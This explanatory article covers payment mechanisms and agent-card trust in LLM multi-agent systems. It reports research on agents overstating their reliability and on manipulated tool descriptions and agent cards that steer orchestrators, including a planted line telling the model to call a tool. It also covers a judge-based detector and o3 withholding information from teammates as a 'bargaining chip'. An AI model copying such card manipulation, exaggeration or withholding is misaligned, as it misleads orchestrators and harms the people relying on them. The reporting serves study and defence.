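The model in the Confidence Game gained by exaggerating because it received a fee for every delegated task, whether or not it succeeded. *Fault tolerant mechanism design* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2008; first version 2002) had already described a payment rule that removes this gain. Under this rule, the agent pays if it fails, and the amounts depend on the other agents' reports instead of its own.

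### Why payments based on reports fail

The rule builds on an auction that the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Suppose agents A and B are both certain to complete a task, A at a cost of \$20 and B at a cost of \$10. Each states its cost, and the agent with the lower stated cost wins and is paid the other's stated cost. If both are honest, B receives \$20 and makes a \$10 profit. B's bid determines whether it wins but not how much it receives, so B can't gain by misstating its cost. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves later extended the idea to more complex decisions, and economists call this family of rules Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanisms.

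Now suppose the agents can fail. The task is worth \$100 to the online shop if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A succeeds 90% of the time at a cost of \$20, and B succeeds 50% of the time at a cost of \$10. The average net value is 0.9 × 100 − 20 = \$70 with A and \$40 with B, so A should get the task.

A VCG mechanism pays the winner the task's expected value minus the net value that the best other agent would have produced. If the orchestrator calculates the expected value from the winner's own report, B can profit by lying. If B claims a 95% chance of success, its reported net value is 95 − 10 = \$85, which beats A's \$70, so B wins. It receives 95 − 70 = \$25 and spends \$10, for a profit of \$15 whether or not it succeeds. Claiming 100% would raise the profit to \$20.

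Porter and colleagues explain that the ordinary rule assumes the buyer's value depends only on which agent gets the task. Here it also depends on how reliable that agent really is, which only the agent knows. By overstating its reliability, B increases the value the orchestrator uses to calculate B's payment. If A also claimed 100%, B would still win because it is cheaper, so the auction would pick the cheapest agent however often it failed.

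### Paying after the outcome

Porter and colleagues base the payment on the actual result instead of the reported chance of success. The winner receives the task's full value if the task succeeds and nothing if it fails. In both cases, the winner pays the highest net value reported by any other agent.

| Payment rule and winner | If the task succeeds | If it fails | Average payment | Average profit after costs |
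|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on reports, B claims 95% | +\$25 | +\$25 | +\$25 | +\$15 |
| Based on the outcome, B claims 95% | +\$30 | −\$70 | −\$20 | −\$30 |
| Based on the outcome, A honestly reports 90% | +\$60 | −\$40 | +\$50 | +\$30 |

B still wins by claiming 95%, but it now expects to lose \$30. Honest A expects to gain \$30.

To state the rule in general, let $V$ be the value of the task, and let $p$ and $c$ be an agent's true chance of success and cost. Its true net value is $s = Vp - c$. The orchestrator picks the agent with the highest reported net value. Let $H$ be the highest net value reported by any other agent, or zero if none is positive. The winner receives

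$$V\mu - H,$$

where $\mu$ is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. Since $\mu$ averages $p$, the winner's expected profit is

$$Vp - H - c = s - H.$$

The winner's report does not appear in this formula, so an agent's report affects only whether it wins. Winning is profitable when $s$ is greater than $H$, and an honest report wins in exactly those cases. Overstating changes the result only when the agent wins a task with $s$ below $H$ and loses money, and understating changes it only when the agent misses a profitable task. If the other agents are honest, $H$ is the net value the task would have produced without this agent, so $s - H$ is the agent's true contribution. For A this is 70 − 40 = \$30.

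The rule also protects the shop from risk, because the shop ends up \$40 ahead whether A succeeds or fails. If A succeeds, the shop gets work worth \$100 and pays \$60. If A fails, the shop collects \$40. A has good reason to make an effort, because its payment is always \$100 higher for success than for failure.

However, an honest report is only one of several that are equally good for A. A could claim 100% and still win on the same terms. The shop can therefore safely use A's report to choose between A and B, but shouldn't use it to decide whether to have a backup ready.

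*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding a payment for accuracy based on the Brier score. An agent that overstates its chance of success by $d$ loses, on average, $d^2$ times the payment's weight, so it maximizes this payment only by reporting its true chance. The paper also shows that an accuracy payment alone is not enough. With a weight of 1, overstating by 0.1 costs an agent 0.01 on average, so exaggeration pays whenever the extra 0.1 gets the agent selected and selection is worth more than 0.01.

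### What an agent can lose

The charge for failure does little to deter an agent that can't pay it. If B has no money, it receives \$30 for success and loses only its \$10 cost if it fails. Claiming 95% then earns it 0.5 × 30 − 10 = \$5 on average, so lying pays again. The shop can require a deposit before work starts, as Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*. A deposit of more than \$10 would make this lie unprofitable for B. But the shop doesn't know B's true chance of success, so only a deposit covering the full \$70 charge is sure to remove the gain.

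Close competition makes the charges larger. If A's nearest rival had a net value of \$69, A would receive \$31 for success and pay \$69 for failure, for an expected profit of \$1. The theory assumes that agents care only about average profit, but a small company might reasonably refuse such a contract, and the shop would lose its best worker.

Porter and colleagues offer a gentler rule for cases where the buyer can check each agent's costs afterwards. The buyer reimburses the agent that did the work for its costs and gives every agent, even those that did not get the task, a small share of the net value produced. With a 10% share, A and B each expect \$7 if A does the work. If B lies and gets the task, it expects only \$4. Each agent does best by being honest, provided the others are honest too.

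This could suit language-model agents, because an orchestrator that runs them can meter their tokens. But small shares give agents little incentive to report honestly. B gives up only \$3 by lying, so it would profit if the lie earned it a reputation or an outside fee worth more than that.

Outside benefits threaten the other rules as well. Zhou and colleagues' mechanism cancels out whatever an agent gains from being selected, which requires knowing the size of that gain. When they misjudged it by 5%, the mechanism made the same selection as it would have with honest reports in only 46.5% of cases.

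### Deciding whether the task succeeded

Someone has to declare whether the work succeeded, and the shop has a financial stake in the answer. If A succeeds and the shop falsely reports a failure, the shop keeps the work and collects \$40 instead of paying \$60, a gain of \$100. Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues (2009), in *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation*, argue that a buyer wants good workers to stay solvent so that it can hire them again. This is a weak safeguard if workers are easy to replace.

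Chen, Xin and colleagues have the buyer commit to a judging method before the agents bid. The judge can still make mistakes, so an agent's best report is its chance of satisfying the judge, which may differ from its chance of doing the work correctly. Suppose a third agent succeeds 30% of the time at a cost of \$10, but the judge also passes 90% of its failures because they look convincing. Its chance of passing is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 93%, so it can honestly report a net value of \$83. If the judge never passes A's failures, this agent beats A's \$70 and wins the task. Chen, Xin and colleagues prove a limit on the loss from such errors, but the limit rises in proportion to the size of the errors.

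When checking is expensive, the shop can check a random sample and scale up the payments. If it checks one task in ten, A pays \$40 every time and receives \$1,000 for each success that the shop checks. A's average profit stays the same, but A loses money on 91% of its tasks and depends on rare large payments. Zhou and colleagues found that checking 10% of results made payments 15 to 30 times as variable as checking all of them. In more than half of their rounds, the sample included none of the six agents.

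### Collusion and jobs with several parts

The winner's payment depends on the runner-up's report, so the two agents can profit by colluding. If B stays out of the auction, $H$ falls from \$40 to zero. A then receives \$100 for success and pays nothing for failure, so its expected profit rises from \$30 to \$70. The shop's gain drops from \$40 to zero. The task still goes to the right agent, so a measure of misallocation would not detect the collusion. One company could do this alone if it owned both agents. Zhou and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem.

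Dividing a job among agents creates a different problem, even if everyone is honest. Porter and colleagues describe two tasks that are worth \$3 together but nothing separately. One agent can do only the first task and another only the second, and both always succeed at no cost. If either agent were missing, the buyer would get nothing, so each agent's contribution is the full \$3. The rule therefore pays each agent \$3, and the buyer spends \$6 on a result worth \$3.

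When the value of one task depends on another, provably no payment rule can always combine four properties: honesty is best for each agent whatever the others do, honest agents expect no loss, the best agents get the work, and the buyer expects no loss. This limit is likely to matter for teams of AI agents, because orchestrators often split jobs into pieces that are useless alone.

Tasks that must happen in sequence add another difficulty, because honesty is then an agent's best policy only when the others are honest. In one of Porter and colleagues' examples, the second agent had to pay 2 whenever the first failed, even though the second then never got to start. The second agent still expected to gain 2.5 overall if the first had reported its chances of success honestly. If the first had lied and was certain to fail, the second would do better to lie as well and avoid the job.

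### Agents that report on one another

Ramchurn and colleagues consider a film company that hires data centres to render images. One of them, PoorRender, reports a high chance of success because it considers its images good enough for a feature film, but the customer disagrees. The customer therefore asks every agent for its opinion of the others and combines the answers into a measure of trust.

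This gives agents a reason to criticise their rivals. In the following example, the task is worth \$100, neither agent has any costs, and trust is the average of the two opinions.

| Who gives the opinion | Agent 1's chance of success | Agent 2's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 60% | 100% |
| Agent 2 | 80% | 60% |
| Average | 70% | 80% |

Agent 2 should win. But if agent 1 says that agent 2 has no chance, agent 2's average falls to 30% and agent 1 wins. A simple extension of Porter and colleagues' rule would use agent 2's opinion of itself and subtract only \$60 from agent 1's payment. Agent 1 would then expect to make 70 − 60 = \$10 by lying, but nothing by being honest.

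Ramchurn and colleagues solve this by paying every agent according to the result, whoever does the work. For example, both agents could receive \$40 if the task succeeds and pay \$60 if it fails. Agent 1 then expects 80 − 60 = \$20 if agent 2 does the work and \$10 if it does the work itself, so it gains by recommending agent 2.

The drawback is that agents may have to pay for failures they had no part in. The buyer can reduce these charges, but it then pays more overall. In one of Ramchurn and colleagues' calculations, agents might put the chance of success as low as 30%, and the buyer kept the charge low enough for even those agents to take part. It could then expect to pay \$100 in total for a task that had an 80% chance of success and was worth only \$80 on average.

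Ramchurn and colleagues don't restrict how the buyer combines opinions, but *Efficient Task Collaboration with Execution Uncertainty* (Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings, 2015) proves that a mechanism of this kind is truthful only if the combination is multilinear. That is, trust must change linearly with each opinion when the others stay fixed. Averaging the opinions meets this condition, but taking the lowest one does not.

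### Honest mistakes

Suppose B believes its chance of success is 95%. It expects a profit of 95 − 10 − 70 = \$15, so it bids honestly, wins, and loses \$30 on average. The payment rule worked as intended, in that B reported what it believed, but the task still went to the wrong agent because a payment can't give an agent information it lacks.

Zhou and colleagues tested six agents, running on two small Qwen models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 200 web searches. Before any payment was introduced, the agents' beliefs about whether their results were relevant had a Brier score of 0.414, whereas always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. Even a perfect payment rule would therefore have produced honest forecasts that were worse than a constant guess.

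When the agents revised their beliefs together, the score improved to 0.198, but the quality of the final search results fell from 0.453 to 0.364, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The revised beliefs were more accurate on average but less useful for choosing whose results to use.

Charges for failure can still help over time, because owners and agents can learn from past results. An owner that keeps losing \$30 per task has a reason to test its agent, correct the agent's forecasts or withdraw the agent. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, some models acting as contractors also became more selective after losing money.

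### Whether a penalty in a prompt is an incentive

A prompt can state that a model will lose \$70 if it fails, but the model has no money to lose. The proofs assume that an agent picks whichever report has the highest expected payoff. A language model might try to maximize the stated payoffs as if playing a game, or it might ignore them.

Zhou and colleagues fixed each agent's search result and evidence, then asked it to state its confidence again under different payoffs. When the prompt described a benefit to being one of the two agents selected, average confidence was 0.218 higher than under a neutral request. Adding a Brier penalty for inaccuracy reduced the increase to 0.070, but 51.6% of the eligible agents still exaggerated enough to cross the cut-off for selection.

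In a second test, the models had a calculator that listed the expected payoff of every permitted report.

| Payment rule, with calculator | Average distance between report and belief | Agents that crossed the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty only | 0.325 | 75.3% |
| Brier penalty, with the benefit of selection cancelled | 0.007 | 2.1% |
| Zhou and colleagues' full mechanism | 0.014 | 0.8% |

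The calculator seems to have helped the models exploit the faulty rule, since more of them crossed the cut-off with it than without it. With it, they were almost completely honest under the two sound rules. But this is weak evidence that models would understand such rules unaided, because a model only had to choose the highest number on a list, and the test without a calculator included neither of the sound rules.

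Models can also misreport when honesty is clearly in their interest. In *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026), four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, bid for items in Vickrey auctions. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, so bidding an item's true value was always best. The models' bids missed the true value by an average of \$3.20, on items worth up to \$49. The models usually planned to bid slightly below the value to keep a profit, which would make sense if winners paid their own bids.

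A short explanation that a bid determines whether a bidder wins, but not how much it pays, reduced the average error to \$1.95. Prompts to think about the other bidders raised it from \$3.16 to \$3.93. More capable models already bid almost truthfully. These results suggest that an orchestrator should explain why honesty is safe as well as state the payment rules, at least for weaker models. However, the bidders knew exactly what each item was worth to them, so the experiment did not test how models report an uncertain chance of success.

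Chen, Xin and colleagues applied an outcome-based payment rule to choosing among 11 language models. Their auction achieved a slightly better balance of quality and cost than five central routers on all six benchmarks. But small trained networks predicted each model's success and supplied the bids, and they did not try to exaggerate. The experiment therefore shows that such an auction can route tasks well when the forecasts are good, but it doesn't show that the payments keep language models honest.

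*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that VCG mechanisms can't guarantee honesty from language models, because a model's preferences depend on its prompt. It proves that for any payment scheme, some set of prompts stops honest reporting from being the best strategy for at least one agent. The proof does not show how common such prompts are. By contrast, *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) concludes that agents in its own design have no rational incentive to overstate their abilities, because they lose utility when their skills don't match a task. This conclusion holds only for agents that maximise the utility function the designers wrote down.

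The objection about prompts is weaker when the company that owns the agent makes and receives the payments. The company's interest in profit doesn't change with the prompt, and it can rewrite the prompt or replace the model if exaggeration becomes expensive. When one company runs the whole team, moving money between its agents changes nothing unless the payments also affect how the agents are built or trained.

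Training can make a payment rule influence a model. Developers who train several agents together sometimes use a "difference reward", which is the team's result minus an estimate of the result without the agent. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) points out that this shares the key property of a VCG payment, which is that the amount subtracted does not depend on the agent's own choice. Training can also reduce honest mistakes, because it changes the model that makes the forecast. Hathidara's reward for matching confidence to outcomes reduced such mistakes in a small model, whereas a penalty in a prompt does not change the model's underlying abilities.

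## Agent cards: choosing an agent by its written description

Payment rules use numbers, such as an agent's cost or its chance of success, but the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol relies mostly on written descriptions. A2A is an open standard that lets agents from different companies give one another tasks. A company that offers an agent publishes an agent card describing it, and an orchestrator that has never used the agent reads the card to decide whether to give it work.

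Google released A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, dates version 1.0 to March 2026 and reports that more than 150 organisations support the protocol. Fewer may use it. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, reports that 5 of 22 AI firms used it in November 2026.

### What a card contains

A card is a file of labelled fields that the company puts at a fixed location on its website, in the ".well-known" folder. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines 14 fields, eight of which are required: the agent's name, description and version, the interfaces other programs use to reach it, the protocol features it supports, the formats it accepts, the formats it returns, and its skills. The protocol features, which the specification calls "capabilities", include whether the agent can send progress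 updates, but not what it is good at.

The capability report in an agent card is its list of skills. Each skill has an identifier, a name, a description and some keywords, and may include example requests. The specification describes skills as behaviours "that the agent is likely to succeed at", and Google Cloud's reference for an older card format uses "highly likely". Neither requires a numerical probability. The standard card has no field for chance of success, price, speed or test results, so an orchestrator can't calculate a calibration gap from it. Developers can add such details through extensions, but an orchestrator will use them only if someone has programmed it to.

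Suppose an outside company offers the online shop an agent to reconcile its refunds. The next table shows an invented card for it.

| Field | Entry on the card | What in A2A would expose a false entry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Refund Reconciler | Nothing |
| Description | "Matches refunds to bank records for online shops" | Nothing |
| Version | 2.1.0 | Nothing |
| Interfaces | An address on the company's website, using A2A 1.0 | The connection fails or returns an error |
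| Protocol features | Sends progress updates | A request for updates returns an error |
| Input formats | Text, spreadsheets, PDF | The agent returns an error for a format it can't accept |
| Output formats | Text, spreadsheets | The orchestrator sees which format comes back |
| Skills | "Finds the bank entry for every refund, including those on scanned statements" | Nothing |
| Provider (optional) | Example Ledger Ltd | A signature, if the orchestrator knows the company's key |

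The name, description, skills and optional provider entry are free text. A mistake in a technical entry usually causes a visible error the first time an orchestrator uses it, but a mistake in the skills usually doesn't. If the Refund Reconciler can't read scanned statements, it can still accept the PDF, attempt the task and return a spreadsheet.

Software can check strictly that a card has every required field. *One Missing Field Keeps 53 Agent Cards Out of the Registry* (2026), a post from the directory APIs.io, describes one such case. But these checks don't catch an invented skill, because the card still has all its fields. An empty field can also count as present. The specification's own example of preparing a card for signing has a blank description and an empty list of skills.

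### From the card to the task

An orchestrator that wants to delegate the refunds through A2A goes through these steps:

1. It collects cards. It can look in the standard location on websites it knows, search a catalogue, or use a list that its developer supplied.
2. If a card has a signature, the orchestrator can verify it.
3. It chooses an agent, typically by putting the free text of the cards into a language model's context.
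4. It connects through the first interface on the card that it supports, and sends the task along with any credentials the agent asks for.
5. The agent can reject the task or start work. It reports its progress until it declares the task completed or failed.

The specification describes steps 4 and 5 in detail but leaves step 3 almost entirely to the developer. Skills have no defined meaning that an ordinary program could match against a task, so Ghumare concludes in the second part of the guide that matching still requires a language model or the developer's own routing table. Routing agents read the skills to decide where to send work, so Ghumare considers the example requests "closer to product copy than to documentation".

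A card also differs from a bid in Contract Net or MarketBench because the company writes it before anyone has seen the task. It can describe how good the agent is at refunds in general, but not whether these particular refunds are unusually hard. In A2A, the agent can first use what it knows about the individual task at step 5, when it may reject the work, but an overconfident agent will accept a task it should reject.

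### What a signature proves

To sign a card, the provider's software puts the contents into a standard layout, so that spacing and field order don't affect the signature. It then uses a private key to calculate a signature from the result. The orchestrator obtains the matching public key, puts the card into the same layout, and checks the signature. If someone has changed any entry since the provider signed the card, the check fails.

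Signing cards helps against impostors. Ghumare describes "shadowing", in which a fake card copies a trusted one and changes only the address, so that tasks go to someone else. The original signature would not match the new address. However, this protection works only if one side signs the card and the other verifies the signature. In AG2, a framework for building agents, developers have to turn on signing and verifying separately, according to its *Card Signing* documentation. The specification recommends that orchestrators verify a signature before trusting a card, but doesn't require it.

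A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the card, but the orchestrator still has to check whose key it is. The signature can include a link to the public key, so an impostor could sign the card with its own key and link to its own public key. An orchestrator can guard against this by checking the key against a list of keys it has already matched to companies.

Suppose the shop has Example Ledger's key on file and the Refund Reconciler's card passes the check. The orchestrator has then confirmed that Example Ledger published this text and that nobody has altered it. The signature would be just as valid if Example Ledger had never tested the agent on scanned statements. It also stays valid if the company later moves the agent to a cheaper model that can't read scans, because the signature covers the card and not the agent.

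### How wording affects the choice

When nothing checks the free text, the choice may depend on who wrote the more persuasive description. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this for tools, which are functions that a language model can call. For each of 258 benchmark requests that needed one tool, they offered the model two copies of that tool. The copies worked identically, so any preference had to come from how the researchers presented them.

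Order mattered even when the descriptions were identical. GPT-4.1 correctly used the first copy in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, while the small model Qwen2.5-7B never correctly used the second. The models in Magentic Marketplace also tended to choose the first offer. To cancel out the effect of order, Faghih and colleagues ran every request twice, swapping the two copies the second time.

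They then added one sentence to one of the descriptions, claiming that the tool was the most effective for its purpose and asking the model to call it whenever possible.

| Model | Correct use of the copy with the claim | Correct use of the unedited copy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.3% | 10.5% | 7.5 to 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9% | 8.5% | 7.8 to 1 |

The sentence affected GPT-4.1's choice more than the order did. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first copy about 80% of the time. After the edit, the unedited copy came first in half of the runs, and GPT-4.1 could have used it correctly in at most 21% of those.

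Part of the effect came from the request to call the tool, which is an instruction rather than a capability report. The claim of effectiveness alone still gave ratios of 4.4 to 1 for GPT-4.1 and 3.2 to 1 for Qwen. When Faghih and colleagues added useful information, an example of how to use the tool, the ratios were only 1.1 to 1 and 1.6 to 1.

In a larger test with ten models, the copy with the sentence beat the unedited one by an average of 81.8% to 7.3%. Extended reasoning did not prevent this, as the reasoning model o4-mini correctly used the edited copy in 87.2% of cases and the unedited copy in none.

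None of these choices was a misallocation, because the two copies were equally good. GPT-4.1 handled 78.9% of the requests correctly when one description included the sentence and 81.0% when both descriptions were the same. The experiment shows how a boast decides the choice between two equally good tools. It doesn't show whether a model would pass over a tool whose description clearly fits the task better, the case that would cost the online shop money.

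The ratios also may not carry over to agents. An agent card is longer than a tool description and lists several skills, which gives an orchestrator more to compare, and newer models have since replaced those that Faghih and colleagues tested. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) cites an experiment by Deshmukh and colleagues in which manipulated cards redirected orchestrators to addresses that an attacker controlled. This shows that a card can steer an orchestrator, but a deliberate attack is different from ordinary exaggeration. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues used 2026 models to look for manipulated cards, so their results don't show how easily those models would be swayed when choosing an agent.

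### Cards on the public internet

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues first looked for cards that companies had published. They checked the standard location on 36.1 million domains from a March 2026 web index and found 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains.

The search probably missed some cards. It covered registered domains, so it would not have found a card on a subdomain or in a private catalogue. The researchers also discarded any card that lacked one of eight required fields. One of those fields, the list of interfaces, was added only in version 1.0, so they would have discarded older cards. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a running tally by APIs.io, lists 421 providers with a card, of which 258 conform to version 1.0.

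Two people read all 310 cards and labelled each one benign, suspicious or malicious. They agreed on 300 and settled the rest by discussion. The final count was 282 benign cards, 27 suspicious and 1 malicious.

The share of published cards that claim false skills could be lower or higher than 9%. The labels covered ten kinds of manipulation, including hidden instructions, deceptive addresses and missing details as well as inflated claims, and Guirao Aguilera and colleagues don't report how many of the 28 cards fell under each, so the share could be lower. It could also be higher, because the readers judged only the text and never gave an agent a task. If a company soberly described a skill that its agent lacks, its card would be among the 282 benign ones.

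One of the cards advertised a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein as having "94.7% accuracy" and the widest protocol support in the industry. According to the card, Einstein "should be the top recommendation" for certain requests. Apart from that last phrase, the card reads like ordinary marketing. Nobody tested the accuracy figure, so it may be correct.

### Inspecting cards before anyone relies on them

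To catch such cards, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built a checker called SECCARD. It first confirms that the required fields are present. It then applies fixed rules to find warning signs such as superlatives, invisible characters, suspicious addresses, and skills that have little to do with the description. Finally, a language model judge reads the card and rates it benign, suspicious or malicious. A card can also contain text meant to mislead the judge, so the judge has no tools or memory, which keeps a successful trick from spreading to the orchestrator.

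The researchers compared nine models as judges on three sets of cards. The first set was the 310 published cards. The second contained 60 benign cards from the first set, kept as controls, and ten manipulated versions of each, one for every kind of manipulation. The third contained 260 manipulated cards that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from scratch. Recall is the share of bad cards that a judge caught.

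| Judge | Published cards: recall | Published cards: benign ones flagged | Altered cards: recall | Altered cards: controls flagged | Synthetic cards: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 97.0% | 1.7% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 28.4% | 92.3% | 6.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 91.0% | 5.0% | 81.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100.0% | 45.7% | 88.0% | 15.0% | 81.9% |
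| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.7% | 17.0% | 86.3% | 15.0% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 68.8% | 0.0% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4% | 44.0% | 64.2% | 26.7% | 63.5% |
| Phi-4 | 100.0% | 46.5% | 56.8% | 26.7% | 42.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 96.4% | 14.9% | 33.7% | 5.0% | 25.8% |

GPT-5.5 did best on the altered cards, with 97.0% recall and false alarms on 1.7% of the controls. Recall on the synthetic cards ranged from 25.8% to 92.3%, depending on the judge. Scoring was stricter on the altered and synthetic cards, where a judge got no credit for rating a malicious card as suspicious. This may explain some of the drop in the weaker models' recall.

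The false-alarm rate of 1.7%, which is one card out of 60, is probably too low. All nine judges flagged a smaller share of the controls than of the 282 benign published cards, even though the controls were supposed to be a random sample of those cards. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, flagged 5.0% of the controls but 25.9% of the full group, a gap that would very rarely arise by chance. Either the controls were unusually clean or something else differed between the two tests.

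The synthetic set contains no benign cards, so a judge that called every card malicious would have scored 100% on it. The published cards are therefore a better guide to everyday use. GPT-5.5 flagged 39 of them, and the human readers had distrusted 25 of those. An orchestrator that rejected every flagged card would have turned away 14 agents whose cards the readers considered fine. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, it would have turned away nearly half of the benign agents.

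### Why a plausible false claim gets through

One of the ten kinds of manipulation was "skill deception", in which a card advertises skills that are misleading, exaggerated or different from what the agent does. GPT-5.5 caught 98% of the altered cards of this kind and 89% of the synthetic ones. From these results, it seems that a good judge could tell when an agent is overstating its ability.

But nobody compared these cards with an agent's performance. The synthetic cards had no agents behind them, and the deceptive skills on the altered cards were text that the researchers had inserted. The judges could therefore detect deception only when a card's wording revealed it. Examples are boasts with superlatives or unsupported figures, and contradictions such as a weather assistant that also offers to trade cryptocurrency.

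The Refund Reconciler's claim about scanned statements contains neither. Imagine ten companies that publish this card word for word, and suppose that only four of their agents can read scans. A judge that sees nothing but the card has no way to treat the four differently from the six. If it flags this wording 5% of the time, it will flag 5% of the false cards and 5% of the true ones. For cards with the same text,

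$$\text{recall} = \text{false-alarm rate},$$

so the inspection tells the orchestrator nothing about which agents have the skill. A better judge wouldn't help, because the missing information isn't on the card.

Inspection can also penalise accurate reports. Even if Einstein had scored 94.7% in an independent test, its card would look boastful to a judge that couldn't see the test. Companies that want their cards to pass would learn to leave such figures out. That would remove the kind of wording that swayed the models in Faghih and colleagues' experiment, but the orchestrator would be left with bland descriptions and little basis for choosing between them.

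Faghih and colleagues expect only limited gains from making models less sensitive to wording, since a tool's description need not match what the tool does. They suggest giving models a record of how each tool has behaved in past use, collected from other agents and combined by a trusted third party or a decentralised system. ERC-8004, a standard for agent registries on the Ethereum blockchain, is one attempt at such a decentralised system. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues likewise propose monitoring agents after they start work to check whether they behave as their cards describe.

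Such evidence would also have to influence the choice of agent, and the free-text registry in EAIR often did not. A program could block scanned statements from going to any agent without a passing test result, regardless of how a model weighs the wording.

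## Understated ability and withheld help

In MarketBench, GPT-5.2's low forecasts led to bids that rarely won, so few results could show that the forecasts were too low. The same thing can happen without an auction when an orchestrator picks the agent that reports the highest ability.

### The able agent that never gets a task

Suppose the online shop's spreadsheet agent has a long record of completing 60% of its refund tasks. A new agent joins and states its chance of success. The orchestrator treats that figure as if it came from five earlier tasks, updates it after each result, and always picks the agent with the higher estimate.

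| New agent | Actual chance | Reported chance | Tasks it receives out of the next 100 | Solved tasks lost through the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database agent | 50% | 90% | About 18, until its estimate falls below 60% | About 2 |
| Coding agent | 80% | 50% | None | 20 |

The shop loses about two solved tasks to the database agent's exaggeration before the orchestrator corrects it. It loses 20 to the coding agent's understatement in the first hundred tasks, and another 20 in the next hundred. Nothing in the log looks wrong, because the spreadsheet agent keeps completing 60% of its tasks as expected.

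### What a trial assignment costs and reveals

The orchestrator can detect understated ability by occasionally giving work to an agent that doesn't look like the best choice. Suppose it gives the new agent ten tasks despite that agent's reported 50% success rate, and switches to that agent if it completes at least seven. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each task passes this trial 88% of the time, and one with a 50% chance passes 17% of the time.

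If the orchestrator then keeps its choice for the other 90 tasks, the trial gains about 18 solved tasks if the agent's true rate is 80% and loses about 2.5 if the report was accurate. The trial is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the true rate is 80% is at least one in eight.

Trying 50 unknown agents on ten tasks each would take 500 tasks. Bandit algorithms, which balance trying uncertain options against using the best one so far, can spread these trials out. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, simulated a buyer and an agent that both learned this way. The agent chose a model and how much effort to spend, and the buyer paid it a share of its output's value. Both came close to the strategies that theory predicts, but the experiment concerned payment and effort, so it doesn't show how well such trials uncover an understated skill.

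### Agents that could help at no cost

A trial reveals an ability only if the agent uses it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested whether language models would help one another when helping had no downside for them.

Ten copies of one model worked in a simulated company for 20 rounds. The researchers divided 100 pieces of information, such as budgets and sales figures, among them. Each agent always had two tasks that each required four pieces, and a public directory showed which agent held each piece. A completed task earned \$10,000 for the agent that submitted it. Requests and replies were free and unlimited, and senders kept a copy of what they sent, so sending information never changed the sender's earnings. The instructions told every agent to cooperate and maximise the company's total revenue.

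An agent that requests everything it needs in one round can submit its tasks in the next. Twenty rounds allow ten of these two-round cycles, so ten agents with two tasks each per cycle can complete about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A simple program completed 204 by always asking, answering and submitting.

Low output could mean that agents withheld information, failed to ask for it, or failed to submit their work. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues had a program take over one side of the exchange. The program either sent every necessary request, leaving the agents to answer, or answered every request truthfully, leaving the agents to ask. The table gives output as a share of the 204 tasks.

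| Model | Normal conditions | Program sends the requests | Program answers the requests | Requests answered under normal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% | 108.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 87.7% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% | 52.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% | 65.9% |
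| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% | 77.0% |

The last column can exceed 100% because it includes information that agents sent without a request.

o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini completed over 90% of the maximum when a program answered for them, but under 20% when they had to answer a full set of requests themselves. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models could do the work but chose to withhold information. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the reverse pattern, sharing readily but asking poorly.

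The evidence for deliberate withholding is strongest for o3. Yadav and colleagues searched the agents' private reasoning from each round for phrases about withholding information or gaining leverage. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's entries, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's, and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. In one entry, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although there was nothing to bargain for under the rules.

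Unwillingness does not explain o3-mini's results well. It answered nearly all requests under normal conditions, and only 0.1% of its entries contained such phrases. Its output also fell from 103 tasks to about 35 when the program sent the requests, which should not have happened if withholding were its main problem. Agents still had to submit their own tasks in this version, and o3-mini submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had all the information, down from 95%. The extra messages may have overwhelmed it.

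Even o3 may have misunderstood the rules. In one entry it planned to delay sending information "so I can retain what I need", though it would have kept its copy anyway. The sample prompt in the paper's appendix tells agents to "transfer" information and doesn't mention that they keep a copy. They could have worked this out from the list of information they held.

### Explicit policies, small rewards and limited visibility

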